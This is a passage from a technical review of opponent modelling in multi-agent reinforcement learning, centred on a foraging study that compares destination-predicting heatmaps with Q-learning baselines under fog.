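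| Layout | GAMMA | GOAT | PIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 163.3 | 165.5 | 249.0 |
| Hallway | 57.7 | 61.5 | 78.1 |
| Forced Coordination | 19.8 | 19.0 | 25.4 |
| Ring | 48.5 | 77.3 | 125.8 |

PIP scored 50% more than GOAT in Open and 63% more in Ring, while its lead in Forced Coordination was smaller than its standard error of 8.9. But PIP also generates its training partners differently, using what both cooks can see, so the table doesn't show how much the second memory contributes.

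To control for size when testing MIX, Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues trained one recurrent encoder, with as many parameters as MIX's four combined, on all four prediction targets. It did worse than MIX in foraging and football. In a version of predator-prey where the prey could see everything, it did no better than a memoryless agent with no opponent model. How a module combines its predictions can therefore matter more than its size. The study doesn't include a recurrent agent trained on reward alone, so it doesn't show whether memory alone would have matched MIX.

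The number of partners may also matter. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* tests this in a signalling game. In each of 16 rounds, one player sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. The other player either guesses the number, earning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong, or passes for 0. It then learns the answer. Different partners use different codes. When the pool of training partners was small, an agent that inferred its partner's intentions and switched to a matching specialist policy did about as well as a single agent. It did better than the single agent as the pool grew.

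The paper's explanation is that the single agent settles on a compromise that works passably with most partners. The game does not require this compromise. If the numbers are random and each has its own signal, a player who remembers the pairs revealed so far and passes when unsure averages about 13 points out of 16. An agent with a good enough memory would therefore hardly need an explicit model of its partner here, but training on reward may not produce this strategy.

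In *Sequence Modeling for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to control some of the units in a *StarCraft II* battle while unfamiliar teammates controlled the rest. The transformer took its units' recent history as input and had no objective for modelling teammates. It outperformed POAM, which has one, with all five types of teammate, and learned in less than half the training steps. However, the transformer chose its units' actions jointly, while each unit under POAM chose its own. Much of the transformer's advantage probably came from this joint control, because it learned about as efficiently as POAM even without the history.

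An agent with a long memory may still fail to adapt. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, tested two kinds of transformer in OvercookedV2. One had learned to imitate records of other agents improving with practice, and the other to predict an expert's action from earlier play. With unfamiliar partners, both often scored below a random player and showed no clear improvement over many episodes. Letting them see the partner's actions didn't solve the problem. Wrong deliveries lose points in this game, so a random player may score relatively well because it seldom delivers anything, but that doesn't explain the lack of improvement. These transformers learned from recordings, whereas Mon-Williams and colleagues' agent could try out an assignment and see how much soup it produced.

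## Foraging with limited vision: a test of when opponent modelling pays

Most papers on opponent models test whether a new model beats the alternatives. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (October 2026), Marcel Petran and Stefan Edelkamp varied the conditions of play to find out when a model helps. They also switched off the model's output after training to test whether the agent uses the prediction, which a probe can't establish.

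Two agents race for food on an 11 × 11 grid with walls. The first to reach a piece of food earns 1 point, or each earns half a point if they arrive together. A game lasts at most 50 steps. Each agent can see up to 2 cells away in "thick fog" and 5 in "thin fog", but not through walls. The dense map has five pieces of food close together in the centre, while the sparse map has seven spread out behind walls. The layouts are symmetric, so two equally good players who collect all the food would average 2.5 points each on the dense map and 3.5 on the sparse one.

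### Predicting a destination

The learner is a deep Q-network, which estimates the long-run value of each move. A separate transformer reads up to 50 of the learner's past observations and predicts the opponent's destination as a heatmap, which assigns a probability to each cell. Each observation comes with a record of what has changed since the last one, so the transformer can detect that the opponent has just moved out of view.

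The transformer learns from where opponents later ended up. After each game, the training program works backwards through the record. If the opponent ate a piece of food at step 20, that cell becomes the correct answer for the steps leading up to it. If the opponent reached no more food, its final position serves instead. The program then blurs the answer, giving each cell c a weight of

G(c) ∝ exp(−d² / 2σ²),

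where d is the distance from c to the true destination. As σ² falls from 2 to 0.5 during training, the weight of a neighbouring cell falls from 78% to 37% of the destination's. A near miss therefore costs less than a distant one, especially early on. The loss is the difference between the blurred answer G and the predicted heatmap Ĝ, after scaling G to sum to 1:

L = Σ G(c) · [log G(c) − log Ĝ(c)].

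The labels require the opponent's true position, which the simulator supplies during training only.

A destination is easier to predict than a series of moves. Yu, Jiang and Lu point out in *Opponent Modeling based on Subgoal Inference* that an opponent heading for a cell two steps up and two across can take any of six shortest routes. Different opponents also often share destinations, so predicting destinations should help with unfamiliar opponents. Their method infers the opponent's goals from the full state of the game. In a foraging test, it scored about the same as its baselines but finished in fewer steps.

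Petran and Edelkamp chose a heatmap over a small latent vector, such as the embeddings that LIAM learns by reconstruction, because they expected the network to make little use of a vector. The Q-network turns the grid into up to 7,744 numbers (64 for each cell), and a vector of perhaps 20 more can easily have too little influence. A heatmap also has the same layout as the grid, so the network can directly relate the opponent's likely destination to the walls, the food and the agent's position. This reasoning is plausible, but the paper reports no test of a small vector. MIX benefited from a 20-number embedding in another foraging game, although its policy didn't process the grid as an image.

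The transformer also has to predict well before the Q-network starts learning. If both start untrained, the first heatmaps are little better than noise, and the Q-network learns to give them almost no weight. It rarely starts using them again, even after the predictions improve. The researchers therefore trained the transformer first, on recorded games between simple programmed players.

### Opponents and training targets

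The learner trained against a greedy forager, which goes for the nearest food it believes is left but gives up on a piece if it believes the learner is closer. The learner was then tested, without further training, against two more opponents. A random forager picks any remaining piece of food and sticks with it until someone eats it. A tracker sees the whole map despite the fog. Of the pieces it can reach before the learner, it picks the one nearest the learner, goes there and waits to deny it to the learner.

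The random forager was new to the Q-network but not to the transformer, because it had appeared in the recorded games. The test therefore measures whether the Q-network's policy transfers to a new opponent, not whether the transformer's predictions do.

The researchers also varied how the Q-network learned. A one-step target is the kind that Hong and colleagues' agent used, the next reward plus the discounted value of the best action after it. A three-step target uses more of the actual rewards before relying on an estimate:

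r_t + γ · r_(t+1) + γ² · r_(t+2) + γ³ · Q(s_(t+3), a*),

where a* is the action that the network rates highest at that point.

The one-step version is more fragile because each estimate learns from the next, so errors are passed back along the whole game. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) identifies this build-up as a likely reason why Q-learning copes badly with long tasks, and finds that looking several steps ahead helps. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the squared error at the start of a task of H steps with n-step targets:

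error² ≈ (H / n) · L + (1 − 1/n)² · H² · A².

L is the average squared error of a single target, and A measures how much the recorded actions differ in value from those the current policy would choose. With H = 50, switching from one-step to three-step targets cuts the first term from 50L to about 17L, if L stays the same. The second term rises from zero because a longer target includes actions that the agent might no longer take.

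The researchers also trained a baseline with the same Q-network but no heatmap. They trained each agent three times for every combination of settings, and each trained agent played 1,000 test games against each opponent.

### Gains on the sparse map

The table gives the opponent-model agent's lead over the baseline on the sparse map, in pieces of food per game. "Blanked" means the researchers replaced the heatmap with zeros during the test games.

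| Opponent | Fog | Three-step: lead | Three-step: blanked | One-step: lead | One-step: blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy forager | Thick | +0.64 | −0.47 | +0.71 | +0.28 |
| Greedy forager | Thin | +0.41 | −0.07 | +1.50 | +0.84 |
| Random forager | Thick | +0.31 | −0.37 | +0.66 | +0.42 |
| Random forager | Thin | +0.52 | +0.28 | +1.16 | +0.92 |
| Tracker | Thick | +0.12 | −0.26 | +0.52 | +0.52 |
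| Tracker | Thin | +0.02 | −0.10 | +1.13 | +0.87 |

With three-step targets, both agents trained successfully. Against the greedy forager in thick fog, the opponent-model agent collected 3.33 pieces and the baseline 2.69. Blanking the opponent-model agent's heatmap reduced its score to 2.23. Blanking removed the agent's whole lead in five of the six cases. Petran and Edelkamp conclude that where training succeeds, the advantage comes from inferring the opponent's goal during the game.

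With one-step targets, the agent kept part of its lead over the baseline against every opponent even when its predictions were blanked, so some of the benefit must have come from training.

### How much blanking can show

The test is more informative when a lead survives blanking than when it disappears. A lead that survives can't come from the current heatmap. A lead may disappear because the agent lost useful information or because it handled the zeros badly. A real heatmap always sums to 1, so the network had never received an empty one. The researchers acknowledge that the drop mixes the two effects.

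The same problem affects research on the inner workings of language models, where *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value and not necessarily neutral. It describes alternatives such as replacing a signal with its average or with its value on a different input. In the foraging game, an average heatmap would be fairly close to the network's usual input but contain no information about the current opponent. A heatmap from another game might give the network false information, as shuffled character vectors did with ToMnet.

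Even with a better replacement, the drop wouldn't measure how much the model helps. Against the greedy forager in thick fog, blanking the heatmap reduced the agent's food by 1.10 pieces, but the baseline, which had learned to play without a heatmap, was only 0.64 behind the intact agent. The drop from blanking is larger because the agent never learned to play without the heatmap.

There is still good reason to think the agent was using real information. With three-step targets, blanking the heatmap hurt performance less in thin fog than in thick fog against all three opponents. The loss was 0.48 in thin fog and 1.10 in thick fog against the greedy forager, 0.24 and 0.67 against the random one, and 0.12 and 0.38 against the tracker. This is what one would expect if the heatmap made up for what the fog hid, since an agent that can see more has less need of a prediction.

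### Steadier training

The baseline often learned poorly with one-step targets. On the sparse map in thick fog, one of its three runs collapsed completely. In thin fog, all three finished with 37% to 46% of an even share of the food. No run of the opponent-model agent collapsed on either map.

Three runs are few, but the evidence for steadier training is stronger than the evidence for most of the other findings. Each agent had six one-step runs on the dense map in thick fog, three with an extra map of remembered positions and three without. All six baseline runs finished below 2.0 pieces of food, and all six opponent-model runs finished above 2.0. If the 12 runs differed only by chance, a separation this clean in the model's favour would occur about one time in 900. Blanking reduced the lead there only slightly, from 0.57 to 0.53 against the greedy forager and from 0.48 to 0.44 against the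 tracker.

In an earlier experiment, *Agent Modeling as Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor, 2019) found a similar effect in a different way, by also training an agent to predict its partner's next action. In one version, the policy never received the prediction, so any benefit had to come from how the extra training changed the layers that the prediction and the policy shared. In a task where two agents carry an object together, the reward of an ordinary agent paired with a hesitant teammate began to fall partway through training, while the predicting agents kept improving.

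That explanation doesn't apply directly here, because the transformer and the Q-network in the foraging study share no layers. The heatmap may instead make the training targets less noisy. For example, a piece of food five steps away might be worth 0.93 if the opponent is heading elsewhere and nothing if the opponent will get there first. A network that can't distinguish the two cases receives targets scattered between 0 and 0.93 for what seems to be the same situation. With a heatmap, it can learn a separate value for each case. Petran and Edelkamp don't isolate the cause, but say it could be the goal predictions or simply the extra input derived from past observations.

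A designer can get much of the same benefit by changing one training setting. Against the greedy forager on the sparse map in thin fog, the one-step baseline collected about 1.67 pieces of food. Adding the opponent model raised this to 3.17, switching to three-step targets without the model raised it to 3.09, and doing both raised it to 3.50. Most of the model's largest reported lead, +1.50, therefore came from fixing a problem that three-step targets also fix. The +0.41 lead that remains with three-step targets is a better estimate of what the model adds to a well-trained agent.

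### When the opponent's goal is the learner

Petran and Edelkamp attribute the lack of a clear gain against the tracker to how little the learner gains from predicting the tracker's goal. A forager's movements reveal its goal, which is a fact about the world that the learner doesn't know. The tracker's goal is to get in the learner's way, and the learner already knows its own position and destination.

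The argument can be put in terms of entropy, H, which measures uncertainty. If g is the opponent's destination, o the learner's current view and τ its past observations, the most that the past can add is

H(g | o) − H(g | o, τ).

Suppose a random forager is equally likely to be heading for any of seven pieces of food, and its recent movements rule out all but two. These past observations reduce the entropy of its destination by 1.26, from 1.95 to 0.69. If the learner's own position already determines where the tracker will go, the entropy is zero from the start and past observations cannot reduce it.

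The tracker in this study doesn't fit that description perfectly. It goes to the nearest food that it can reach before the learner. Which food that is depends on the tracker's position, which fog can hide. This may be why blanking still reduced the agent's food by 0.38 pieces against the tracker in thick fog. The researchers suggest that the heatmap was showing the tracker's approach.

The thin-fog results support the argument better than the thick-fog ones. In thin fog, the variation between the three runs gives a 95% confidence interval for the lead of roughly 0.24 to 0.58 against the greedy forager and −0.20 to 0.24 against the tracker. In thick fog, the interval against the tracker is about −0.85 to 1.09, so the true lead there could be as large as the +0.64 observed against the greedy forager. The +0.31 lead against the random forager in thick fog is also compatible with no effect.

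Confidence intervals based on so few runs are rough. *Position* (2024), a paper on benchmarking in reinforcement learning, notes that highly cited work often relies on one, three or five runs. It finds that a common method for calculating confidence intervals is unreliable with so few runs, and that reliable intervals would take at least 20 to 50 times more computing.

Tracking reduces the tracker's own intake by about 2.2 pieces of food and the learner's by only about one. Roughly half the food on the sparse map goes uneaten. One player's loss is always the other's gain only if the players finish the food, so the paper's description of the game as constant-sum does not hold here. A tracker rewarded for its own score would probably go back to foraging.

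### When food is plentiful

On the dense map, both agents did about equally well whenever the baseline trained successfully. In those settings, the model's lead against the greedy forager was at most 0.23 pieces of food, and about 0.05 with three-step targets in thin fog. Some agents got more than an even share of the food, because the greedy forager makes mistakes that a trained agent can exploit.

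The model adds little on the dense map because if the opponent takes a piece of food first, another is close by. Suppose good predictions save the learner from two lost races per game. If each lost race wastes 2 steps on the dense map and 10 on the sparse one, the learner saves 4 steps out of 50 on the dense map and 20 out of 50 on the sparse one. Prediction helps only when a wrong guess does significant harm, just as LILI's influence helped only when some of the opponent's strategies were worth more than others.

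This also makes the dense map a weak test of the information argument. Both agents score near the maximum there, so even useful predictions could raise the score very little, and a small lead doesn't mean that the predictions were poor.

### Memory or modelling

The baseline received only its current surroundings, while the transformer received up to 50 past observations. The heatmap is calculated from those observations, so it adds no information about the opponent. An agent with enough memory could in principle infer the same information without a separate model. The comparison therefore doesn't distinguish the benefit of modelling the opponent from that of memory.

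One of the study's variations suggests that memory matters a good deal. In some runs, both agents also received a "belief map" of the estimated positions of the food and the opponent, which they updated whenever they saw either. The table gives the model's lead over the baseline against the greedy forager on the sparse map, averaged over one-step and three-step training.

| Fog | Without belief map | With belief map |
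|---|---|---|
| Thick | +0.90 | +0.60 |
| Thin | +0.96 | +0.04 |

In thin fog, this simple form of memory removed nearly all of the lead. The baseline improved from 68% to 84% of an even share, or by about 0.56 pieces of food, while the opponent-model agent got worse by about 0.36 pieces, for reasons the paper doesn't explain. In thick fog the opponent-model agent kept a sizeable lead, but the average includes one-step runs, so some of that lead probably comes from steadier training.

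The test lacks a comparison with an agent that reads the same 50 observations but learns only from reward. Such an agent could be a strong competitor. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2021) tested a carefully tuned recurrent agent on tasks with hidden information. The agent learned faster and scored higher than more specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments.

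A fair comparison would also have to account for the pre-training. The transformer was trained on games between both kinds of forager before the Q-network began to learn, and the baseline had no such pre-training. The food and starting positions never change, so part of what the transformer learned may be specific to these two maps.

The researchers left the collapsed baseline run out of the paired comparisons, which makes the model's lead look smaller but leaves only two runs in those rows. All the opponents follow fixed rules, so the study doesn't show what would happen if an opponent learned to disguise its destination. An opponent that knew about the heatmap could walk towards one piece of food and then turn to another.

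Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues provide some independent evidence that an opponent model is more valuable when information is hidden. They compared two versions of predator-prey, one where the prey saw only nearby predators and one where it always saw them all. MIX's lead over an agent with no opponent model was larger when the prey saw only nearby predators. They also tested a memoryless agent that made the same four kinds of prediction as MIX but used them only as extra training tasks. It beat the agent with no model when the prey's vision was limited, but not when the predators were always visible.

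An agent can also do worse with an opponent model than without one if the model is trained to predict a poorly chosen target. In the same study, Yu and colleagues' method, which represents the opponent's goal as a future state of the whole game, scored below the agent with no model in one version of predator-prey with hidden predators. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to reconstruct the whole state from a partial view. The foraging heatmap has to predict much less, only a single cell.
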